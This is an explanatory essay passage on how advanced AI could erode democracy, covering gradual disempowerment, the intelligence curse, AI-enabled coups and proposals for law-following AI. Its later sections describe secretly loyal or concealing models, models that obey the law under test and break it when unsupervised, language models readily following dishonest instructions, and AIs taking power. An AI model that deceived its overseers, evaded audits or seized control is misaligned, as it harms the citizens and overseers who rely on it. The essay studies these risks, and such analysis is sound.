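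History offers some support for both sides. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent to the victims could not recover their money and became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Robbing one group harmed commerce more widely, as the argument predicts, but the harm did not stop the Inquisition. In North America, a clear boundary between groups allowed European settlers to take land from its inhabitants while continuing to enforce property law among themselves.

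The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also imagines a city whose founding law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice decide by running across a board marked with options, and the human inhabitants must obey. It is easy to predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, though nobody could say when the arrangement would end or what would replace it. On this view, a world in which AIs did everything and people still owned almost everything would be just as unstable.

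Unlike the mice, people can negotiate, bring lawsuits and understand a threat. They would also start with nearly all the chips, factories and money, and AIs that traded for these things might grow faster than AIs that tried to build their own economy. These differences matter most while AIs are only somewhat more capable than people. The mice are a better comparison for vastly superior AIs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that law would not restrain the most powerful ones. The disagreement is largely about how long the rough balance between people and AIs would last, and whether people could use that time to build protections that would remain afterward.

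### How people could lose their property lawfully

People could also lose what they own even if every court applied the law correctly. Suppose a farmer has 20 hectares and earns 500 a year from each. AI companies could earn 10,000 a year from each hectare by covering it with data centres. Parliament then introduces a land tax of 9,900 a hectare. The farmer owes 198,000 a year, earns 10,000 and has to sell. A buyer would keep only 100 a hectare after tax, so a buyer who wanted a 5% return would pay 40,000 for the farm. Before the data centres and the tax, it would have sold for 200,000 at the same return.

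Nobody has robbed the farmer, but control over taxes and spending matters as much to him as his title to the land. If the government shared the revenue among its citizens, he might even be better off, since his former land now brings in 198,000 a year. If it spent the money on more computing power, he would have lost his farm and his living.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* partly avoids this problem by using "law" to mean rules that stop some groups from dominating others. Under that definition, a statute that allowed people to steal from one nationality would break the law. The land tax is harder to classify because it applies equally to every owner. AIs would also have no reason to fear the precedent it set, since they could afford to pay.

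Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse case, in which a human government taxes AIs so heavily that their property rights become worthless. They think governments would have reason to hold back, because such taxes would destroy the gains from trading with AIs. The same incentive would protect people from an AI-run government only while people had something the AIs wanted to buy.

### Votes, and people who own nothing

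The argument from self-interest covers the parts of the law that AIs would use themselves, chiefly contracts, property and courts. AIs would have much less reason to protect elections. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants without citizenship and of foreign companies, though neither can vote in federal elections. They use this to suggest that AIs might not need political rights. But it also means that commercial law can work well for those who have no political power, so AIs could go on trading securely in a country where people's votes no longer counted. They might object if an unaccountable government threatened their own property, but only until that property was safe.

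The argument applies least to people without property. Hanson's retirees have savings, but many people live almost entirely on wages and would have little property for the law to protect if their wages stopped. They would depend on transfers funded largely by taxes on AIs or their owners.

Supporters of giving AIs a stake in the legal system compare them with working taxpayers, who help to support retired strangers because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming outlaws. AIs might accept moderate taxes for the same reason. But pensioners can also vote against a government that tries to cut their pensions. AIs that wanted secure property would have good reason to support a party that promised to use legal means to abolish the transfers their taxes fund.

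## The objection that institutions neglect people they no longer need

Pensioners' votes help to protect their pensions. So does the government's need for their working children, who staff its tax offices, hospitals and army. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect people more than voting does, and that AI could remove it. They argue that people could lose their influence over AI systems, ministries and companies even if every AI system did what its owner asked, every ministry and company pursued its ordinary aims, and no one tried to become a dictator.

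### The argument in six steps

The argument covers economies and cultures as well as governments. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Governments, economies and cultures now broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way through explicit control, such as voting, and through the implicit control that comes from being needed.
3. If AI takes over people's work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
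4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

The objection depends most on step 3. Applied to government, this step means that votes lose their power once the state no longer needs the voters' work, taxes or military service. If votes still had power, people could use them to correct much of what the other steps predict.

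Whether people keep the vote might depend on how much the government needs their work. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 70 of it from taxes on wages. It cancels an election, and a third of all workers stay home in protest. While the strike lasts, the government loses about 23% of its revenue. If 95 of the 100 came from AI companies and only 5 from taxes on wages, the same strike would cost it less than 2%. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that when ordinary people contribute less, a state loses less by taking away their liberties.

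David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, restated the case in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he said. He said he would be very scared of a human dictator who needed nobody, but not very scared of a machine government that still needed people for important work.

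Duvenaud, like the research von Knebel reviews, traces people's schooling and rights to what rulers needed from them. His example is Prussia, which began educating its population in the 1700s to supply capable soldiers for its musket armies, although the elite disliked the idea. He reasons that if people gained schooling and rights through competition, they could also lose them through it.

But people have often been needed without gaining much power or many rights. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and gave them enough food to keep working, but the workers had no vote and hardly any rights. Rulers' need for people is a better explanation of why they keep people alive than of why they let them govern. Something else, such as the ability to organise, must have turned usefulness into political power, and it might survive automation better than usefulness does.

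Nobody can test step 3 directly, because no country has ever held elections while needing nothing from its voters. States that live on oil revenue are the closest comparison, but even they need people to guard the wells and run the ministries. Goldstein and Salib would reject step 3, because in their model a leader serves the majority to stay in office, regardless of who does the country's work.

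### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ties between a state and its people that AI could weaken. One is tax. Most governments rely largely on taxing what their citizens earn, so they gain from schools, hospitals and conditions in which people can do skilled work. The journalist Chris Dorrell calculates in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain in 2024. If AI did most of the work, governments would have to raise that money from the profits of AI companies, and would gain little by educating people.

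A government that no longer needed its people might still depend on large technology companies for taxes. Dorrell warns that such a state could come to answer to a narrower group of corporate interests. A minister who relied on three companies for most of the budget would pay attention to their requests. The government might then have little power over those companies while keeping a great deal of power over everyone else.

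The tax argument may exaggerate the leverage people have now. In Britain and the United States, employers deduct tax from wages before paying workers, so few employees could withhold it in protest. They can stop working, but that hurts the government mainly because it needs what they produce. People would therefore lose more leverage if their work were no longer needed than if they merely stopped being taxpayers.

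A government also depends on its people to serve as soldiers, police officers and intelligence staff. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government badly mistreats the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Replacing them with machines would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a state find and stop a protest before anybody reached the street. Duvenaud adds that people's jobs often give them the means to protest. Canadian truck drivers who opposed a vaccine requirement blocked the capital's streets with their trucks for weeks, but he points out that nobody would have a truck to bring after automation.

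The legal system depends on people to write, interpret and enforce laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the drafting and interpretation, and perhaps judicial decisions too. The law would lose some of the leniency that human officials show, and it could become so complex that nobody could use it without an AI.

Most people already need a lawyer to understand a complicated contract, and many cannot afford one. Cheap AI advice could make the law more accessible to them than it has ever been. The danger is that if lawyers, judges and legislators also lose the ability to understand the law, a citizen who doubts her AI's explanation of a statute could only ask another AI.

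### Why governments would loosen the ties

A government that saw these dangers might still go ahead. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push it to do so. Suppose two countries begin with equal economies. One insists on human approval for important decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other drops the requirement and grows by 8%. After 25 years the second economy is about twice the size of the first, and can pay for a much larger army.

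Cost also gives governments a reason to replace civil servants with AI systems, which can process far more information, work all night and apply a new regulation almost at once. Governments may also want tighter control, which would appeal to reformers fighting corruption as much as to autocrats. If a government can control its AI officials, they won't take bribes, build rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience.

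These pressures could leave elections in place but reduce what they decide. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects any party that wins office to have little room to act, and that he does not especially fear one party seizing power and keeping it. He expects candidates to promise to save jobs or keep people in charge of important decisions, find no workable way to do it, and disappoint their voters. At the next election, the voters will choose somebody else who makes the same promise.

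The pressure to replace people depends on how much a country loses by keeping them involved. It is probably strongest in the armed forces, where a slow decision can lose a battle, and much weaker in a family court. A country could automate its tax office and still keep human judges and police officers without losing much. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to overcome a population with money, free time and a strong interest in defending its rights.

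### Elections under relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy spends 100 units a year and people direct 90 of them. If the economy grows to 10,000 units and people direct 300, they have more than three times as much to spend, but their share has fallen from 90% to 3%, and the rest of the spending no longer depends much on what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the ability to meet their basic needs or protect their basic freedoms.

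Imagine a country under relative disempowerment that votes every four years. Crime is low, hospitals have no waiting lists and everybody receives a comfortable monthly income. A party wins an election by promising to end the recording of conversations in public places. The new minister asks the ministry's AI to draft the law. The AI replies that the law would conflict with 3,000 other provisions and raise the crime rate. A review board, using another AI, agrees. The minister can't check either answer and drops the plan. Four years later, a different party wins with the same promise, and the same thing happens. Nobody has broken a law or rigged a vote, and most people are content.

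The advice in this example might be correct. Ministers already drop promises after civil servants explain the difficulties, and voters are sometimes better off for it. People have lost control only if the minister could not have gone ahead after hearing the advice and deciding to accept the drawbacks.

In a scenario of absolute disempowerment some decades later, the country still holds elections. Demand from data centres has raised the price of land and electricity, and the monthly income no longer covers food and heating. Parliament votes to raise it. The systems that run the treasury treat the vote as a source of error and prevent it from affecting their decisions. When people try to organise a march, the police already know about it. Citizens can't challenge the treasury in court because no human understands the rules that govern it.

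Kulveit and colleagues describe each element of this second picture as a possibility: scarce resources that people can no longer afford, law that nobody can follow, and a state that regards human decisions as a security risk. They say much less about how a country would get from the first picture to the second. At some point a treasury would have to start ignoring a parliament it had previously obeyed. That looks more like a seizure of power than a drift, and Duvenaud himself thinks the most likely future is a gradual loss followed by a much faster one, such as a coup.

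### When the state pays everyone's income

Goldstein and Salib expect that voters who lost their jobs could demand an income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would repair the economic damage but make people dependent on the state just as its own reasons to serve them were weakening.

Suppose a worker pays 12,000 a year in tax and receives public services worth 10,000. Each side would lose something if the other stopped contributing, so she has some economic influence over the government. After AGI, she pays nothing and receives 30,000, which the government collects from AI companies. If it stops paying her, it saves 30,000 and she loses everything she lives on. The government now has a great deal of economic influence over her, and she no longer has any to use in return.

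This kind of dependence could also set citizens against one another. When people earn a living by producing things, one person's success usually takes nothing from their neighbours. In a published extract from the interview, Duvenaud compares people who share a fixed state income to baby birds, each calling for food that another would otherwise get. If 100 people share 100 units equally and 20 of them persuade the government to double their payments, those 20 get 2 units each and the other 80 get 0.75 each instead of 1. Everyone therefore has a reason to campaign for a larger share and to want other people's campaigns to fail. Duvenaud acknowledges that everyone could gain if people campaigned together for a larger total.

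He expects governments to respond badly. He argues that democracies can tolerate protests now partly because most people have to be at work. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing to do but agitate, a state that allowed today's methods of protest might collapse, so it would restrict them. The state would also no longer need people to move about freely for the economy. He points to New Brunswick in Canada, where the government banned walks in the woods during a forest fire season but let industrial work continue.

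One ban during a fire season is weak evidence for a general rule. Retired people already have free time, depend on the state and vote in large numbers, and they have not made democracies ungovernable. The comparison is imperfect because working people fund most of retirees' pensions. Still, it suggests that citizens without work might turn to voting more than to revolt, provided that elections still worked.

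The form of people's income also affects how easily a government can take it away. A government can cut a monthly payment by amending its budget. If people instead owned shares in the AI companies, the government would have to tax the shares heavily or confiscate them, which would be harder to present as routine.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaced human labour would remove the first reason. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it keeps improving and never runs out.

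A common reply is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may prefer human teachers, but doubt that anyone would pay for the schools, since governments fund education largely to produce workers they can tax, and parents without wages could not pay the fees. This argument underestimates parents if they can still vote for school funding, but it does show that a preference for human workers doesn't help those workers unless someone can pay them.

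Drago and Laine would also conclude that the curse was taking hold if AI companies came to supply as much of a state's revenue as oil does in some countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The same warning sign would appear in a country whose voters had chosen to tax AI companies heavily and share out the proceeds, so it can show that a state depends on AI companies but not how the state treats its people.

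The main difference from *Gradual Disempowerment* is who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who keep control, at least for a while, and stop investing in everyone else. They worry about a permanent aristocracy of those who owned capital when AI arrived. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think that the powerful could lose control too, as the economy, culture and the state drift towards ends that no human chose. Duvenaud's example is the English landowners before industrialisation, who had land, connections and a clear view of what was happening, yet saw most of the new wealth go to others. Those others were still human, though, and the landowners did not starve. Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive account of how the human owners of an AI economy would lose even a small share of its income.

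Drago and Laine are also more hopeful about a solution. They deny that the outcome is inevitable and want to change the incentives behind it. They would use technical protections against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. They would spread AI widely, first as tools that make people more productive and later as systems that answer to individual users. They would also strengthen democratic institutions, which they think are probably necessary to escape the curse.

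The plan to make people more productive conflicts with its proponents' own prediction that firms will replace junior staff, then managers, and finally some chief executives. They expect that AI will eventually do better without human help and that firms slow to replace people will lose out to competitors. Tools that assist workers would then keep people valuable only until the tools worked better alone. Widespread ownership of AI avoids this problem because owners can draw an income without being useful.

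### Would people notice in time?

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people would notice they were losing power and stop it, even though people usually resist such losses. The loss could happen during an economic boom, when rising incomes and better public services could hide it. The institutions people would use to resist would also be changing. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing the law and public attitudes. When these campaigns succeeded, the companies would earn more money to spend on further campaigns.

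AI advisers could make people much better at resisting. An adviser loyal to its user might warn her that a dull-looking bill would weaken the courts, explain which candidate opposed it and help her organise against it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it might not be enough.

He argues that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to work together to prevent it. Many people saw the First World War coming, and their efforts to stay safe helped cause it. Companies grow more bureaucratic even though everyone in them can see it happening. Good advice can help each person understand what is wrong, but it doesn't make anyone else cooperate.

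Coordination sometimes succeeds. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely kept to the agreement. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have stronger reasons to evade a restriction the more it makes them give up, and restrictions on AGI could make them give up far more than the ozone agreement did. Within a single country, elections already allow millions of people to act together, so Duvenaud's examples apply better to relations between rival states than to voters facing their own government.

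He also doubts that governments would let citizens have fully loyal advisers. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI should refuse to help build a bomb. A government might then forbid it to help with hateful speech, later with disruptive protests, and finally with any effective campaign against the government. Officials would have unrestricted AI, while the public had a restricted version. A government that openly banned advice to the opposition would already have escaped the voters' control, so such a ban cannot explain how it escaped. The argument is more convincing if the government adds small restrictions over time, most of which voters support when they are introduced.

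### Measures and remedies

Because the loss would be gradual, Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure it. In the economy, they suggest tracking the share of income that goes to AI separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. Labour's share in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. They would also count how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. For politics, they propose measuring how complicated legislation is, how far governments rely on AI in law, policy and security, and how much democratic procedures still influence results.

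The last of these matters most and is the hardest to measure. Researchers could compare what winning parties promised with what governments then did, but parties break promises for many reasons. The complexity of legislation is easier to measure but less informative, because some laws, such as tax codes, were hard to read long before AI.

Some proposed remedies would limit AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may own, and tax its revenues to support people and subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies would look for ways round them and countries without them could gain an advantage. The limits would therefore need international agreement.

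Other proposals would strengthen people's influence through measures such as faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people be able to understand what AI produces in fields such as law, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Just holding more votes might not help, though. Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever was shaping public opinion.

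The more pessimistic *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) claims that standard safeguards would only delay the loss. In its simulation, people's capacity to challenge AI decisions falls too far to recover within 15 to 20 years without safeguards and within 25 to 35 years with them. These figures come from equations Sahoo wrote, not from any real government, so they are weak evidence about how long a country would have or whether its safeguards would fail.

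Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Duvenaud thinks the difficulty is partly timing. People have a great deal of influence now but are bad at coordinating, especially across borders. AI could make agreements much easier to reach and enforce, but people may have lost their influence by then. He therefore wants better forecasting, government and coordination while institutions still have reason to listen to people.

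## The objection that whoever commands the AI could overrule the voters

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but a president, a general or the head of an AI company might also deliberately use AI to take power, or to keep it after losing an election. People with such ambitions have always needed thousands of others to help them, and some have refused. AI officials and soldiers could do the same work without refusing.

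### Why taking power has needed many people

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations alarmed Congress and the public, and Nixon left office within ten months. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives this as one example of how people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders limits their leaders. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and employees have exposed wrongdoing by their companies.

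Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 50 people, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 8% of the time. With only 3 such people, it gets through about 86% of the time.

The need for human supporters has made it harder to seize power but has not reliably prevented it. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and every one of them relied on such supporters. People watch one another when deciding whether to resist, and a soldier who thinks a coup has already succeeded has little reason to oppose it, so plotters try to make success look inevitable.

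If a thousand copies of one AI model replaced a thousand officials, they would act more like one official, because they would share the same training and usually respond to the same order in the same way. If the model obeyed an illegal order, there might be nobody left to stop it. If it refused, a leader couldn't get round the refusal by asking the next official in line, as Nixon did. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whom the developers trained the model to obey.

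### How a small group could use AI to take power

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, along with robots that can replace soldiers. These capabilities were well beyond what existed when the report appeared.

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. Forethought imagines how this could happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. An army rushes to buy AI-controlled robots because a rival country is doing the same. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, while the lawyers insist that they obey the law. The developers train the robots to do both, but nobody decides what they should do when the two conflict. Years later, the head of state gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

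An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the people it is supposed to serve. The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to build the next generation of models to serve him in secret. Those models would then help build their successors, and the company might eventually sell some of them to the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. It expects both concealment and detection to improve. Outside auditors would be at a disadvantage if their AI were weaker than the company's, or if the company restricted what they could examine.

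A small group might instead have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. It could use this AI to break into military systems or to build weapons without employing workers who might expose the plan. It could also work within ordinary politics. A head of state with the best strategists and lawyers ever available could win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and gradually remove checks on his power. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every opposition donor's tax return and leave the ruling party's donors alone. Taking power through ordinary politics would require no robot soldiers, so it could happen earlier than the other possibilities and would be harder to recognise as a coup.

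Once in power, such a leader would be hard to remove. AI could replace strikers, and the leader could even dismiss the allies who had helped him. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition (the supporters he needs to stay in power) might shrink to almost nobody.

Forethought's scenarios are illustrations, and it doesn't estimate how likely they are. They all require one person to command most of the important AI or to have much better AI than courts, legislators and rivals do. A country would be much harder to take over if many institutions had similar systems under separate command.

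### Democracy as a promise the rich cannot easily withdraw

Even a leader who could seize power might see little to gain from it. A 2006 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson helps show when elites would rather share power than fight for it. Goldstein and Salib draw from it the argument that elites share power because they fear revolt.

In the model, a country has a rich elite and a poor majority. Before democracy, the rich decide how much of their income to give to the poor, who can accept this or revolt. A revolt may fail, and it destroys part of what there is to share.

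Suppose the country's yearly income is 100 and the poor hold 20 of it. A revolt would destroy 40, and the winners would take the remaining 60. If the poor have a 50% chance of winning, they can expect 30, so the rich must offer them 10 more to prevent a revolt. The rich gain from this, because they keep 70 instead of an expected 30. If the poor have only a 10% chance, they can expect 6, which is less than they already hold, and the rich offer nothing. In this example, the offers stop once the chance of success falls below one in three, so AI could end them without making revolt impossible.

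But a revolt's chance of success changes from year to year. A lost war, for example, may weaken a government only briefly. Suppose the poor have a 50% chance this year and will have a 10% chance in each of the next nine years. If the damage from a revolt is permanent and the losers get nothing, a revolt now gives the poor an even chance of 60 a year for ten years, which is worth 300. The rich can match this by promising 30 a year, but the poor know that from next year the rich will have no reason to pay the extra 10. Even if the rich gave up their whole income this year, the poor would receive 100 now and 20 in each of the following nine years, or 280 in total, so they would do better to revolt.

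Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable because the median voter, who is poor, then sets the tax rate every year, so the payments continue after the danger of revolt has passed. The rich might want to end the arrangement when revolt is unlikely, but the vote is hard to take back without a coup.

If AI made revolt hopeless, the rich in an autocracy would never need to offer the vote. In a democracy people already have the vote, so whether they keep it depends more on how difficult a coup would be. Suppose the rich keep 70 units of wealth under democracy, would have 80 after a successful coup and would lose everything after a failed one. A coup is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 87.5%. Plotters who depend on thousands of soldiers can rarely be that confident, but the commander of an AI army might be.

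The temptation to stage a coup grows as voters redistribute more. If they raised taxes until the rich kept only 40, a 50% chance of success would be enough to make a coup worthwhile. The owners of AI, who would pay most of those taxes, might also control the systems needed for a coup. This calculation counts only money. Many rich people would not overthrow their government even if they would profit, but a coup might need only a few who were willing.

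### Would citizens or AIs restrain a ruler?

Goldstein and Salib doubt that citizens would become harmless. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that new technology may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Leaders might then have more to fear from citizens than they do today, and more reason to make promises they couldn't withdraw.

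But a weapon that makes a revolt more likely to succeed may also make it more destructive. If new weapons raised the poor's chance of winning to 90% but raised the damage from 40 to 80, the winners would have only 20 to share. The poor could then expect 18, less than the 20 they already hold. Cheap weapons would also be available to minorities. Fifty people who had one could threaten an elected government as easily as they could threaten a dictator.

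Goldstein and Salib also question whether a ruler could rely on an AI army indefinitely. AI agents might have their own goals, which could bring them into conflict with the ruler. If the agents owned very little, they might want taxes and transfers for the same reasons poor citizens do, and the ruler would then have to bargain with them despite no longer having to bargain with people.

This reply works only if the AIs' goals differ from the ruler's, and a ruler would try hard to buy AIs whose goals didn't. Even if the AIs did force the ruler to share power, which would make the ruler less secure, voters might be no better off, because the AIs might have no reason to include people in the bargain.

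A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, went further and argued that a coup would make it much easier for AIs with other aims to take power themselves. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. Forethought accepts that this could happen. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway, and if the AIs then took power, everyone would lose control of the country.

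### A state too weak to govern

One way to prevent a coup is to keep the government from having the best AI, or to make sure that many other people have it too. If this goes too far, the government could lose control of the country, even if voters still fully control the government.

Bullock and colleagues describe this danger with another idea from Acemoglu and Robinson, the "narrow corridor" in which free societies exist. The corridor lies between two kinds of state, both named after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's image of the sovereign. A despotic Leviathan is so strong that it suppresses society, while an absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide basic services. Countries stay in the corridor only while state and society grow stronger together, and a new technology can upset the balance.

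Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that industrialisation gave ordinary people more power over elites, because factory employment made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies in the early twentieth century adapted by introducing social security and formal bargaining between employers and unions.

AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Police now usually check camera footage after somebody reports a crime. An AI could watch every camera all the time, which would give the state far more power over its citizens. But a government can regulate only what it can see and measure, and citizens and companies could use AI to hide their activity behind intricate financial structures, false identities and billions of transactions between software agents. Digital payments have already had both effects. They helped suppress black markets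 in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new opportunities.

Suppose a tax office can trace the owners of 10,000 companies a year, and a wealthy family's AI can register 10,000 companies in an afternoon, each owning part of another. Parliament could raise the wealth tax as high as voters wanted, but the office wouldn't know whom to bill. The office could use AI to trace the owners, and might succeed if its system were at least as good as the family's. Bullock and colleagues expect this kind of contest to continue, with no guarantee that the state would win.

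Private power could also become too concentrated for a government to resist. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a future in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Governments therefore have reason both to adopt AI quickly and to go slowly. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warns that bad actors will outmaneuver governments that move too slowly, and that governments that move too fast and carelessly will open the way to surveillance.

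A similar tension arises over who should have access to the best systems. Forethought wants AI that is good at political strategy and general analysis to be available to the public wherever possible, and otherwise to legislators from several parties, auditors and journalists. It would give AI that is good at hacking first to those who defend important systems, and would place AI weapons research under close government supervision. This reduces the conflict between preventing a coup and preventing disorder but doesn't remove it, because the officials who supervise weapons research are among the people who might attempt a coup.

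### AI that refuses illegal orders

The same uniformity that would make an AI workforce dangerous could make it a better safeguard than human officials. If every copy of a model refused illegal orders, a leader couldn't find one willing to carry them out. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their user or owner tells them to. It covers agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and could therefore commit many of the crimes that people commit with computers.

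In the imagined disability agency, every copy of the AI would refuse the minister who wanted to cut off a district that had voted against him. He would have to replace the model or change the law, and either would be more visible than a quiet instruction. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to check that AI agents will behave this way before entrusting them with government power.

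Law normally imposes duties on people and companies, so the proposal would also need a legal basis. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for this in Spanish law but has more doubts about the engineering. She warns that a model might obey the law during testing and break it once supervision weakened. A secretly loyal model would be built to do this, so testing its behaviour would not be enough. Auditors would also need to examine the model's internal workings and its training data.

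### How readily people and AI follow dishonest instructions

Experiments suggest that AI systems do not reliably refuse by default. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In many of the studies, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. When people reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest.

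Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. Among those who did so by setting it a general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five remained honest. They could profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie. Politicians could do the same. A minister might ask an AI to make sure that the party did well in a region without saying how.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either people or language models to carry out. When asked to cheat outright, human agents complied fully in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, while the rate for language models was mostly between 60% and 95%. Explicitly prohibiting the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

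The difference matters more when a task needs several people. If it needed five and each had a 40% chance of complying, all five would comply about 1% of the time, provided they decided independently. Five copies of a model that nearly always complied would rarely block it.

The results are good evidence that a model can be helpful and widely used without having an ordinary person's scruples, but they are much weaker evidence about what an AI soldier would do. Misreporting a die roll for a small amount of money is much less serious than helping with a coup, and developers work harder to stop models from assisting with serious crimes. Newer models may also behave differently from those in the study, and people might obey a general more readily than they would obey a stranger in an experiment.

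### Who interprets the law, and who can change it

A model that always followed the law would still have to know what the law was, which may be in dispute during a constitutional crisis. Suppose a president declares an emergency and dissolves parliament. The speaker says the decree is invalid, and the supreme court has not yet ruled. The AI police guarding the parliament building have to decide whether to let the members in.

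Forethought considers several ways to handle such cases and finds problems with all of them. If the AI follows the private intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, those people gain enormous power. If it defers completely to a court, the judges could declare themselves the country's rulers, and the AI would enforce their ruling. Human soldiers would probably ignore such a ruling. If the AI relies on its own reading of the text, it may act on a loophole that nobody had noticed. Forethought recommends testing both the rules and the models on a vast number of difficult cases, including absurd ones. Testing should reduce surprises, but it can't determine who is right when legitimate authorities disagree.

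An AI might also misunderstand the facts. It often knows less than a human official about what is happening around it, and those in charge can feed it false information. An AI that would refuse to arrest members of parliament might agree if somebody convinced it that a court had convicted them of treason. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Forethought gives the example of building a secret loyalty into a model, which would need a specific prohibition.

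The hardest case is a leader who changes the law first. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested many opposition members, and Nazi stormtroopers intimidated others at the vote. An AI official that followed only the written law would have obeyed the cabinet's decrees from then on.

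Designers could tell AI officials to disregard laws that parliament passed under threat, or laws that abolished elections. But most attacks on democracy are less obvious. A bill to change how the country appoints judges might be a reasonable reform or the beginning of a dictatorship. If voters elected the government to pass it, AI officials who refused to apply it would be overruling those voters. Giving AI officials more freedom to reject bad laws therefore also gives their designers more power over parliament.

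Besides obedience to the law, Forethought therefore suggests rules that would make a leader depend on many people again. No one person should command enough military AI to carry out a coup, and large operations should need approval from several senior officials. Armed forces should buy from more than one supplier, in case one has tampered with its systems. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to handle any domestic uprising. These rules would slow the armed forces somewhat, and governments might abandon them in a war. Their advantage is that they don't require an AI to decide who the lawful government is.

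Supporters of law-following AI don't claim to have answered these questions. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the technology "plausibly desirable" in a later workshop report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

Leaders could remove any of these safeguards if they were determined enough. Forethought thinks they would still help, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Today's leaders also don't know who will be in a position to attempt a coup in ten years, which gives them a reason to agree to limits now.

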